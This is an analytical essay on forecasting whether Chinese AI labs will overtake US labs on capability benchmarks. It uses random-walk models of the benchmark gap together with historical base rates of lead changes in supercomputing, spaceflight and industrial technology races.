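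A hostile or careless evaluator could also run a Chinese model badly. To guard against this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA Diamond. It did the same for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and reproduced a second of Z.ai's published results. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. These are good checks for faulty installation, but they are weaker for long tasks, where the software around the model matters more and CAISI used the same general-purpose setup for most tests.

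A better objection, for anyone forecasting public models, is that CAISI ran the ability tests with the external filters switched off on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which ordinary users can't do. Testing without filters is the right way to measure what American labs can build, but it overstates the ability available to the public, especially in cybersecurity.

There is also a dispute about whether the gap is widening. CAISI described the American lead as roughly eight months and did not say it was growing, but its scale gives the latest American models a bigger jump than Epoch AI's index (the ECI) does. CAISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was about 200 points above GPT-5 and that GPT-5.5 was 261 points above Claude Opus 4.6. The same two steps are 5.3 and 2.9 points on the ECI. GPT-5.5 gained most in cybersecurity, private software tasks and abstract reasoning, which count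 for much of CAISI's total.

The gap on the ECI did widen earlier. On the May figures, the best American model was less than 2 points above the best Chinese one in late July 2025, almost 8 points above it at the end of December, and still almost 8 in late April 2026. Ihle and colleagues found the lag in months growing from January 2025 onwards on both public and private tests, while AISI found it shrinking in cybersecurity over much the same period. The evidence supports a wider gap in general ability in early 2026 than in mid-2025, but not a steady trend in either direction.

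### Whether there is one ability to measure

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score, so a model with a higher score should have better odds on every task. But V4 Pro narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, despite an ability score 199 points lower.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, shows a sharper contrast. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent and Kimi solved 40 per cent, so GPT-5's odds of success were about four times as high. On SMT 2025, a mathematics test, Kimi led 93.1 to 91.8. If every task within a test were equally hard, GPT-5 would be about 250 Elo points better at hacking and 30 points worse at mathematics, so a single ability score could not describe both differences.

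The lags disagree in the same way, even on whether the gap is larger in cybersecurity or overall. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months overall in the spring and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Different models, dates and rules account for some of this, so it would be rash to conclude that Chinese labs are especially weak or especially strong at hacking.

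There is still a good case for a general ability. Models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, and CAISI chose its one-number formula partly because it predicted results well. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which predicted that Claude 3 Opus would score slightly under 50 per cent on GPQA Diamond; its actual score was 50.4 per cent. But much of this success comes from comparing models released years apart. Models improved at nearly everything between 2023 and 2026, so any two tests will be strongly correlated over the whole period. That correlation is little help in comparing two leading models released in the same month, one of which may be better at mathematics and the other at security.

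The mix of tests matters again for those close comparisons. CAISI openly gives each field equal weight. The ECI has no such weights, which scaling01 counts as an advantage over the Intelligence Index, but a field with many benchmarks will still have more influence on the estimate. With a gap of eight points, this hardly affects who is ahead, since changes in the data have usually moved scores by two or three. If a Chinese model came within two or three points, the lead on the ECI could depend on whether Epoch AI had added more mathematics tests or more security tests that year.

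## Projecting the gap a year ahead

Turning an eight-point gap on the ECI into a probability requires an assumption about how the gap will change. The simplest is that the recent trend will continue. In the summer of 2026, two writers used that assumption to predict when Chinese labs would overtake US labs, and one of the predicted dates has now passed.

### Crossover dates

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight-line projection reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin offered that date half as a joke, then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag was flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately.

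Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the same day, 3 December. The straight line was therefore wrong by three months, and the flat average was wrong by almost two months in the other direction. Neither comparison is exact, because Raschka used a different index.

In July, scaling01 fitted a curve to the successive best models of each country. The Chinese curve overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never does on the ECI. In the same post, scaling01 also fitted curves to individual labs. On the Intelligence Index, Moonshot's curve overtakes Anthropic's in February 2027. OpenAI was on nearly the same path as Anthropic, so a Chinese lead would follow at about that time. The two Intelligence Index dates come from the same scores and are most of a year apart only because one is based on curves for countries and the other on curves for labs.

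The projected gap widens when the leading lab is also improving fastest. On the ECI, scaling01 found that Anthropic was improving fastest, at 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot.

### Why the two indexes gave different answers

One possible reason is saturation, since the Intelligence Index can't go above 100. If scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve and the leader always stays one unit of ability ahead, the two models might score 50 and 27 early on, and 95 and 88 later. A straight line through those gaps, 23 points and then 7, would soon reach zero even though the lead in ability hadn't changed.

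This is a good reason to distrust charts of the score gap, but it doesn't explain these dates very well. scaling01 used S-shaped curves, which allow for the ceiling, and checked that Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher peak rates of improvement after undoing the compression. Compression doesn't affect Dborin's lag in months either, because it doesn't change the date on which one model passed another's score.

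The content of the tests seems more important. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index in July, and Dborin found that nearly all of the catching up was in coding. The ECI draws on a wider set of benchmarks, including the very hard mathematics on which Kimi K3 did poorly.

The start date matters too. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index only since about August to October 2025, so the late-2027 crossover depends heavily on less than a year of data. Projections from the ECI also change with the start date. In September 2026, Epoch AI published scores for models released up to 13 August, when the American lead was 5.2 points. A line from the gap in November 2024 to that point reaches zero in the spring of 2030, while one from February 2025 slopes upwards and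 never reaches zero. A line from May 2026 reaches zero in early November 2026, but the gap didn't close then.

### How the projections fared

Nobody can check the late-2027 date yet, and nobody will ever be able to check it exactly, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the index behind it. So far the gap has not moved the way the projection requires. It was three points in July and three again on 23 October. Four days later, on the harder tests of version 5, it was 12, and by early December new American models had widened it to 18. (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it at 11 to 12 points on 4 December, but those figures match the version 5 scores of 27 October, before the November releases.)

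scaling01 also expected that the talk of catching up would stop once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. It took longer than that. As Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported, Moonshot's October model passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The American lead became large again only after that, first with the new tests and then with the American releases of November.

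The projection of no crossover on the ECI has done better, although US models improved faster than expected. Epoch AI's trend line for the world's best model rises by 14 points a year. For mid-November it gave a score of about 168, with a 90 per cent interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. The trend had fitted well for two years, but within a few months it was about six points too low, an error larger than the entire US lead in August.

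### A random-walk model

A single line gives a date but no probability. A random walk gives a probability, by treating the change in the gap as a steady drift plus unpredictable movements up and down. It needs three numbers:

- g is the gap today, in points, with the United States ahead.
- μ (mu) is the drift, the average number of points by which the gap widens in a year. If the gap tends to narrow, μ is negative.
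- σ (sigma) is the spread, the standard deviation of a year's change around that average. About two years in three, the change will be within σ of μ.

A year from now, the gap follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on g + μ with a standard deviation of σ. China leads on the last day if the gap has fallen below zero, so the fixed-date chance is

Φ(−(g + μ)/σ)

Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point given in standard deviations from the middle. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(−1) is 16 per cent and Φ(−2) is 2 per cent.

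The chance that China leads at any time during the year is

Φ(−(g + μ)/σ) + e^(−2gμ/σ²) × Φ(−(g − μ)/σ)

The constant e is about 2.718. The first term is the fixed-date chance, and the second is the chance that China takes the lead during the year but loses it by the end.

A convenient value for g is the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI measured between closed and open-weight models from January to May 2026. If σ is 5 and the drift μ is zero, then −(8 + 0)/5 is −1.6, and Φ(−1.6) is about 5.5 per cent. Zero drift also makes the factor in front of the second term 1, so the two terms are equal and the any-time chance is exactly double the fixed-date chance, or about 11 per cent.

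The doubling arises because, once the gap reaches zero, a walk without drift is equally likely to go up or down. Each path that ends the year with China ahead therefore has an equally likely mirror image in which China drew level but ended the year behind.

If the gap tends to widen by 3 points a year, the fixed-date chance is Φ(−11/5), or 1.4 per cent. The second term is e^(−48/25) × Φ(−1), or 0.147 × 0.159, which is 2.3 per cent. The total is just under 4 per cent. The table shows other cases, all starting from a gap of 8 points and using assumed values of μ and σ.

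| Drift μ | Spread σ | China leads at year end | China leads at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 11% |
| +3 (widening) | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| −3 (narrowing) | 5 | 16% | 25% |
| 0 | 8 | 16% | 32% |
| +3 (widening) | 8 | 8% | 21% |

The spread matters as much as the drift, because only an unusually large change can close a gap of this size in a year. The ratio between the last two columns depends on the drift, so it isn't always two. If the gap tends to widen, a US lab that loses the lead usually regains it, so many Chinese leads gained during the year are lost by December. A Chinese lead is more likely to last if the gap tends to narrow.

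The starting gap also has a large effect. With σ at 5 and no drift, the August gap of 5.2 points gives a 15 per cent chance that a Chinese lab leads at year end and a 30 per cent chance that one leads at some point during the year. With a gap of 12 points, those chances fall to 1 and 2 per cent. The gap in December 2026 was probably well above 8 points, since Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points above Kimi K3, though Kimi K3.1 Pro must have closed some of that.

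An any-time chance should also fall as the year goes on, even if the gap stays the same. The spread grows with the square root of time, so over half a year it is 5 × √0.5, or about 3.5 points. If the gap is still 8 points in July, the any-time chance for the rest of the year is about 2 per cent. Someone who still gives January's 11 per cent in July is implicitly forecasting a much more volatile second half.

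### Estimating the drift and the spread

Epoch AI's table of scores is enough for a rough estimate. For each date, one takes the highest score among the American models released by then and subtracts the highest Chinese one. At three-month intervals, Epoch AI's September figures give:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B | 4.7 |
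| 13 November 2024 | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 |
| 13 February 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 |
| 13 May 2025 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.3 |
| 13 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.2 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 8.0 |
| 13 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 |

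The gap grew by half a point in two years, so the estimated drift is about a quarter of a point a year, which is practically zero. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is the spread divided by the square root of the number of years, here 5/√2, or about 3.5 points a year. With two years of data, we therefore can't distinguish a gap that tends to widen by 3 points a year from one that tends to narrow by 3.

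A longer record doesn't settle how the gap will change over the next year. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged around 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, only a point below the figure for early 2026.

Uncertainty about the drift makes a reversal more likely than the simple formula implies. If the drift is centred on zero with a standard error of 3.5 points, the total uncertainty about next year's gap is √(5² + 3.5²), or about 6.1 points. The chance that Chinese labs lead on a fixed date a year from now, starting 8 points behind, then rises from 5 to about 10 per cent.

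The eight quarterly changes in the gap have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the gap followed a random walk, the standard deviation of yearly changes would be twice that, or 7.8. But the gap changed by less than a point from August 2024 to August 2025, and by less than a point again in the following year. Across all five twelve-month periods in the table, the standard deviation is 3.3. An assumed standard deviation of 5 is between these two estimates, and 8 is close to the higher one.

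The estimates disagree because the gap doesn't behave quite like a random walk. Large changes have tended to reverse within a few months, when the other country released its next model. If the gap fluctuates around a stable average, China is less likely to take the lead than the table of probabilities suggests. The nine gaps average 6.2 points with a standard deviation of 2.4, and a normal distribution with those values gives China about a 1 in 200 chance of being ahead on any given day. Nine observations seem too few to support such a low probability, especially since the gap in late 2026 may have moved outside its old range.

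### Release dates

The gap stays still for weeks and then jumps, but the formula assumes that it moves a little every day. On 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the gap was 13.6 points. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January, and by then the gap was 3.0. A random walk with a yearly spread of 5 points has a spread of only 1.5 over those 34 days, so a fall of more than 10 points should almost never happen. The formula therefore overstates how safe a medium-sized lead is over a short period.

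Jumps can also lower the any-time chance. The any-time formula includes every momentary dip below zero, but a gap that changes only at releases has fewer chances to dip. If the gap changes twelve times a year, in normally distributed steps with the same yearly spread, the any-time chance from a gap of 8 falls from 11 to about 8 per cent. Which of the two effects is larger depends on how often very big jumps occur, and there have been too few to estimate that well.

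The order of releases can create a short lead even if neither country has changed its pace. On the September figures, the smallest American lead since mid-2024 was 2.7 points. The gap narrowed to that level on 25 July 2025, when a new Qwen model was released, and widened 13 days later with the release of GPT-5. If Qwen had scored three points more, China would have led for those 13 days. That would have been enough for a yes on whether China would lead at any time in the year, but not on whether it would lead at year-end.

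From September 2024 to June 2026, American labs set a new ECI record every 53 days on average, each about two points above the last. If a Chinese model had narrowly taken the lead on a random day in that period, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance of a new American record within four weeks. Part A of the model question requires a lead to last for five Mondays in a row, a span of four weeks, so it would exclude many narrow leads.

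The time of year may also matter. The best American score rose on 17 December 2024, on 11 December 2025 and in November 2026, which makes 31 December an unfavourable date for a Chinese lead. Chinese labs often release models shortly before the Lunar New Year. DeepSeek-R1 came out nine days before it in 2025, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba released models in the week before it in 2026. In 2027 the Lunar New Year falls on 6 February. Two years are weak evidence of a pattern, but if a question asks whether a Chinese lab will lead at any time, a forecaster might reasonably expect that to be more likely in January and February than in December.

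Release timing also distorts estimates of the drift. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models went quiet for two months: has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) describes a bleak autumn for Chinese AI, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagships and people asked whether Chinese models were finished. Then one release cut the gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Someone measuring the trend since July would have found a rapidly widening gap on 22 October and no change two days later.

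佘 is not quite right to say that Chinese labs had released only cheaper "Flash" models since late July. Epoch AI's table also has two larger ones from August, Qwen 3.8 Max and an update of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither beat Kimi K3, so the best Chinese score did not change.

### Errors in the scores and the number of labs

A model can lead on a published measure without being better. Based on Epoch AI's intervals, the standard error is about 1.5 points for Kimi K3's score and 2 points for Claude Fable 5's. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a Chinese model that was really 3 points behind would appear ahead about one time in nine. The chance may be lower, since both scores come partly from the same benchmarks and share some of their errors.

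Such a false lead counts as a real one if the question depends on published scores. This matters very little when the gap is 12 points and a lot when it is 3. Errors also add to the measured spread because each new record holder's score has its own error, so some of the 7.8 points is probably noise.

The random walk also treats each country as one competitor, but a country's best score is the highest of several labs' scores. In August, Moonshot had 157.3 points, Alibaba 156.4 and DeepSeek 155.2, so any of the three could plausibly have produced the next Chinese record. If four labs each had an independent 3 per cent chance of taking the lead, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 11 per cent. Because the labs all depend on similar chips and methods, their chances aren't independent, and the combined chance would be lower.

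To overtake the US, a Chinese lab has to beat every American lab at once, so a bad year at one American lab may not be enough to let it take the lead. Without Anthropic, the August gap would still have been 4.4 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Claude Fable 5. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index, but not Anthropic's.

The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, as with private testing on Arena. This bias slightly favours whichever country has more models scoring close to its own best.

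### Changes of pace

Estimates of μ and σ from past data are useful only if the future resembles the past. That assumption failed in April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent. At roughly the same time, labs began to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for the two kinds of model, with growth of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Extending the slower line to June 2026 gives about 144 points, whereas the best model at that time scored 162.

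A change in the pace of progress affects the gap only if it happens in one country before the other. In 2024 it happened first in the United States. The gap jumped from 4.7 to 11.3 points on the day OpenAI released o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1 brought it down to 3.0 four months later. Cloutier and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Mixtral, a French model from December 2023, seemed to bring open-weight models close to GPT-4, and then GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o pulled ahead.

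In both cases the new development began with an American lab. A Chinese lab could find the next one first, and past gaps don't show how likely that is. A forecaster can allow for this by putting some weight on a larger spread. With no drift and a gap of 8 points, giving 80 per cent weight to a spread of 5 and 20 per cent to a spread of 8 produces about an 8 per cent chance of a Chinese lead at the end of the year and a 15 per cent chance of one at any time during it.

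## How often the lead changed in past technology races

No Chinese model has led the ECI so far, so it has no lead changes to count. Older technology races have had many, and a forecaster can use their frequency as a base rate to compare with a projection of the gap. This works best for races in which someone measured all sides the same way for many years, because otherwise people will disagree about who was ahead and when. The best such record is the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993.

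### From a count to a yearly chance

If the lead changed hands k times in T years, the hazard rate is k/T, the expected number of reversals per year. The chance of at least one reversal in a year is

1 − e^(−k/T)

If the lead changed k times in T years, and a year is split into n short periods, each period has a k/(nT) chance of a reversal. The chance of no reversal that year is (1 − k/(nT))^n, which approaches e^(−k/T) as the periods get shorter. Two reversals in ten years give a hazard rate of 0.2 and an 18 per cent chance of at least one reversal in a given year. The chance is slightly lower than the rate because some years would have more than one reversal.

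The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one reversal doesn't make the next more or less likely. It gives the chance that the lead changes at any time during the period, not the chance that the challenger is ahead on a particular date.

### Fourteen reversals on the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack, a test of how many calculations per second a computer performs while solving a huge set of equations. The test has stayed much the same for 33 years, far longer than any AI benchmark has. The table below lists every edition in which first place moved to a different country, based on TOP500's history of its first-placed machines and its *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

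| Edition | New leader | Machine | Speed relative to the old leader | Years the country stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 2.1 times | 0.5 |
| June 1994 | United States | Paragon | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| November 1994 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel (upgraded) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| June 1997 | United States | ASCI Red | 2.9 | 5 |
| June 2002 | Japan | Earth Simulator | 5.0 | 2.5 |
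| November 2004 | United States | BlueGene/L | 2.0 | 6 |
| November 2010 | China | Tianhe-1A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| June 2011 | Japan | K computer | 3.2 | 1 |
| June 2012 | United States | Sequoia | 1.6 | 1 |
| June 2013 | China | Tianhe-2 | 1.9 | 5 |
| June 2018 | United States | Summit | 1.3 | 2 |
| June 2020 | Japan | Fugaku | 2.8 | 2 |
| June 2022 | United States | Frontier | 2.5 | 4 |
| June 2026 | China | LineShine | 1.2 | Still first |

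LineShine kept first place in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). So there were 14 reversals in the 33.5 years from June 1993 to November 2026. That is a hazard rate of 0.42 per year, or a 34 per cent chance of at least one reversal in a given year. As a rough check, 13 of the 34 calendar years (38 per cent) had at least one reversal.

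The reversals were unevenly spaced. The United States was first for six years up to November 2010, and then the lead changed four times in less than three years. China then stayed first for five years.

A machine counts for the country where it is located, whoever made the parts. Tianhe-2, which kept China first from 2013 to 2015, ran on American processors from Intel. LineShine uses a Chinese processor.

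### Which reversals to count

The 34 per cent includes Japan's leads and the times when the United States regained first place. A forecaster estimating the chance that the United States will lose the lead should count only its losses, and only the years when it led. American machines were first in 38 of the 68 editions, or 19 years' worth, and lost first place seven times, which gives a 31 per cent chance of losing the lead in a given year.

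Four of those losses were to Japan, so they don't matter for a question about China. If only the best American and Chinese machines are compared, the United States led for 26.5 years and lost the lead three times, in 2010, 2013 and 2026. The yearly chance of losing the lead falls to 11 per cent. But China had no machine near the top for most of the 1990s, so those years were hardly a contest. Since November 2010, when China first took the lead, the United States has lost it twice in nine years of leading, or 20 per cent a year.

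These figures all come from the same list, but the largest is three times the smallest. They are also imprecise because the counts are small. With three losses in 26.5 years, a 90 per cent interval for the yearly chance runs from 3 to 25 per cent.

The TOP500 also gives some idea of how much the chance of losing the lead at any time within a year differs from the chance of being behind at the end of it. After 12 of the 38 editions that the United States led, another country was first six months later, a year later, or both. After 11 of them, another country was first a year later. The two counts are almost the same because a supercomputer usually keeps its place for a year or more. New records come much faster in AI, so many more leads could begin and end within the year.

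### The machines China did not submit

A computer appears on the list only if its operator runs the Linpack test and submits the result. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, after the US government had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions. A Chinese scientist blamed "trade frictions" and said research institutions had halted submissions indefinitely, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. China still had 173 machines on the list in June 2022, the most of any country. By November 2026 it had 18, Xinhua reported, and the United States had 163.

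The list probably missed at least one reversal as a result. Data Center Dynamics, citing a report based on an anonymous source, wrote that a machine called OceanLight had sustained 1.05 exaflops on Linpack in March 2021. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Japan's Fugaku officially led at the time, with 0.44 exaflops. A second Chinese machine, Tianhe-3, had reportedly reached about the same speed as OceanLight.

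An anonymous source is weak evidence on its own, and this one also described a programme to build a 20-exaflop computer by 2025, nine times as fast as LineShine. But Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 and introduced the Linpack test it uses, told the South China Morning Post that the machines existed and that researchers had published papers about using them. He did not know their exact speed because he had not received a Linpack result from either.

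If OceanLight was as fast as reported, China took the lead from Japan in 2021 and lost it in June 2022 to the American machine Frontier, which ran at 1.1 exaflops. Counting OceanLight would raise the total number of reversals from 14 to 15. In the comparison between the United States and China alone, the number of times the United States lost the lead would rise from three to four, and the yearly chance of such a loss from 11 to 15 per cent.

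China may have stayed ahead after 2022. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* reported Dongarra's view that the United States, which then had two exascale machines on the list, was probably behind. However, this comparison is partly about the number of machines, and China's reported three may not include the fastest one. Ling reported Dongarra's speculation that the United States might impose further restrictions if China were seen to have the top computer.

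Even the date of the latest reversal is uncertain. LineShine debuted on the list in first place in June 2026, when its operator disclosed the result, but the machine may have reached that speed earlier. Addison Snell, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, was surprised by the disclosure rather than the performance. AI rankings similarly omit models that labs keep internal.

Which country leads also depends on the test. China's LineShine took the lead on the TOP500's main test, but in June 2026 it was fourth on HPL-MxP, behind three American machines. HPL-MxP allows less precise arithmetic and is closer to the work of training AI. LineShine reached 7.9 exaflops on it, compared with 16.7 for the American El Capitan.

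### Spaceflight and nuclear weapons

The space race is the best-known contest in which the lead went back and forth, but a list of "firsts" is a poor way to count reversals. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, put the first person in space in April 1961 and carried out the first spacewalk in March 1965. The United States completed the first docking in March 1966 and the first crewed Moon landing in July 1969. The Soviet Union then launched the first space station in April 1971. Counting only these achievements gives two reversals, but including others could give several more.

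The record for the longest human spaceflight is easier to use because it is a single number that either side could beat. The Soviet Union held it from 1961. The United States took it in August 1965 with an eight-day flight, lost it in June 1970 and regained it in 1973 on Skylab. The Soviet Union took it back in March 1978. The lead therefore changed four times in the 30.7 years from the first human flight to the end of the Soviet Union, which gives a yearly chance of 12 per cent. Nobody has taken the record from Russia since. If the count continues to 2026, the yearly chance falls to 6 per cent, although the Americans weren't trying to win the record back for much of that time.

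The lead in nuclear weapons changed much less often. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientists in many countries understood in advance how important the weapon could be, which makes the case closer to AI than most. The Soviet Union passed the United States in number of warheads in the late 1970s. One reversal between 1949 and 1991 gives a yearly chance of 2 per cent. Warhead counts are a crude measure of the lead, since a country with 25,000 warheads isn't meaningfully behind one with 26,000.

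The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several of these races in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using a table of the years in which countries first had capabilities such as atomic bombs, satellites and human spaceflight. The runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind the leader. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union, while the Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. The lag that Raschka calculated for the best Chinese AI model in December 2026 is about three months, which is at the short end of that range.

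However, a short lag doesn't show how often the lead changed. A country that builds its first bomb four years late has only matched the leader's old achievement. The table is more useful for showing that a country only months behind has a realistic chance of reaching a new kind of capability first. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, although the United States had been first to build both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb.

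### Chips, solar panels, cars and research papers

Industrial leads have changed less often, and the former leaders have mostly not regained them. American companies dominated the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip, after Intel introduced one in 1970. Japanese companies passed them in sales in the early 1980s, and South Korean companies passed the Japanese in the late 1990s. Two reversals in 55 years give a yearly chance of about 4 per cent. The United States never regained the lead in memory. Japan also took the lead in total chip sales in 1986, but the United States regained it in 1993. By then, microprocessors, where American companies were strong, had become a much larger part of the market.

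In solar cells, Japan passed the United States in yearly production in 1999, and China passed Japan by 2008. Those two changes between 1995 and 2025 give a 6 per cent chance of a lead change in any one year. In electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, the United States had the largest yearly sales from 2011 until China passed it in 2015. That one change between 2011 and 2025 gives a yearly chance of 7 per cent.

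The rate also depends on how often someone checks who is ahead. In annual sales of fully electric cars from 2023 through 2025, the lead changed once between the American company Tesla and the Chinese company BYD, when BYD passed Tesla in 2025. It changed three times in quarterly sales, with BYD passing Tesla at the end of 2023, Tesla regaining the lead in early 2024, and BYD retaking it at the end of that year. A question about AI that counts a lead on any single day will therefore produce more reversals than these annual figures suggest.

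The 2024 edition of the Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), compares countries' shares of the most-cited tenth of research papers in 64 technologies. The United States led in 60 of them for 2003 to 2007 but in only seven for 2019 to 2023, while China went from leading in three to leading in 57. If the United States led in the same seven in the earlier period, the hazard rate for losing a lead is −ln(7/60) divided by the 16 years between the two periods, or 0.13, which gives a 13 per cent chance of losing a given lead each year.

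This is the broadest sample, but it amounts to fewer than 60 separate races. Chinese research grew in nearly every field at the same time, so most of the lost leads have the same cause. The tracker also counts papers rather than products. China led ASPI's ranking for research on advanced aircraft engines while its C919 airliner flew with engines from a French-American company. Similarly, a country can produce more of the best AI papers without having the best model.

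### When a follower overtakes

A constant hazard rate treats reversals as random. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), the economists Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon accept that some reversals may be luck but propose a reason why leaders keep their position for a long time and then lose it.

Their model has two countries, Britain and the United States, that can make food and manufactured goods. Workers become more productive at manufacturing with practice, and what they learn stays within their country. Britain starts ahead and does all the manufacturing, so only British workers get better at it. Ordinary progress therefore widens Britain's lead, though the gains get smaller as the technology matures.

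A new technology then appears. It will eventually be better than the old one, but at first it is worse than what experienced British workers can do with the old methods, so British companies don't adopt it. American companies pay lower wages and have little experience to lose. For them, the new technology is profitable if

A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ

Here A₂(0) is a worker's output with the new technology before anyone has practised it. A₁(K) is a British worker's output with the old technology after K units of experience, and μ is the share of spending that goes on manufactured goods. The right-hand side is also the American wage divided by the British wage.

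If μ is 0.6, American wages are two-thirds of British wages. Suppose a British worker makes 100 units a day with the old technology. American companies will adopt the new one if a worker can make more than 67 units a day with it from the start. At 70 units, they can undercut British goods. American workers then improve quickly, and if the new technology is good enough, they pass the British, who are still using the old one. If the new technology yields only 60 units at first, nobody adopts it and Britain stays ahead.

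Under this theory, a Chinese lead is more likely to come from a new method of building AI than from better use of the current one. LineShine is a loose parallel, since its designers had little access to American accelerators and built a leading machine without any. But the theory fits AI imperfectly. In the model, no British company tries the new technology early, because its competitors would learn as much from the attempt as it would. An AI lab can keep much of what it learns to itself, and a rich one can pursue old and new methods at once. OpenAI was the leader in 2024 when it released the first of the new reasoning models.

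AI knowledge also crosses borders more easily than in the model, through papers, open-weight models and distillation. This helps a follower stay close, but a company that can cheaply copy the leader has less reason to risk money on something new. A lead may also reinforce itself. RAND has modelled how a temporary lead in advanced AI could become lasting, by tracking the gaps between two economies in technology quality, adoption and amount of hardware.

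### Zero reversals in AI

Epoch AI's figures show no reversal on the ECI from 2023 to August 2026. A reversal that autumn is very unlikely, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind on the Intelligence Index in October and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record in November. The count is therefore zero reversals in about four years.

With k equal to zero, the hazard formula gives a chance of zero, which is obviously too confident after four years. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary year with a reversal and one without:

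chance next year = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 reversals in n = 4 years, the chance is 1/6, or 17 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds only half a year with a reversal and half a year without one, so the chance is (s + ½) / (n + 1) = 0.5/5, or 10 per cent.

Counting in months instead of years makes little difference. After 48 months without a reversal, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of at least one in the next twelve, and the Jeffreys prior still gives about 10 per cent. The choice between the rules matters more, and we can't settle it from the data. With no data, either rule would give a 50 per cent chance of a reversal in a year, which is higher than the rate in any of the historical races above. The Jeffreys figure seems better here because the Jeffreys prior gives that starting point the weight of one imaginary year of data, while Laplace's rule gives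 it the weight of two.

Neither rule accounts for how close the contest was. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, so 2023 did not seriously test the American lead. Leaving that year out raises the Jeffreys estimate from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Oddly, removing the leader's safest year makes the lead look less safe, because the rules use only the number of years.

Adding four years of AI without a reversal to the US–China supercomputer record gives three losses of the lead in 30.5 years, or 9 per cent a year. This treats a year of AI as equivalent to a year of supercomputing, which is a large assumption.

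### How far to trust a base rate

Most of these cases are famous partly because the lead changed. People remember Japanese memory chips and Chinese solar panels but rarely cite PC operating systems or web search, where American companies have led the world market for decades. A sample picked from memory will therefore overstate how often the lead changes. The TOP500 is less prone to this bias because its editors began the list in 1993 without knowing whether the lead would change. Still, American machines had been the fastest for most of the previous half century, so a longer record would have a lower rate of change.

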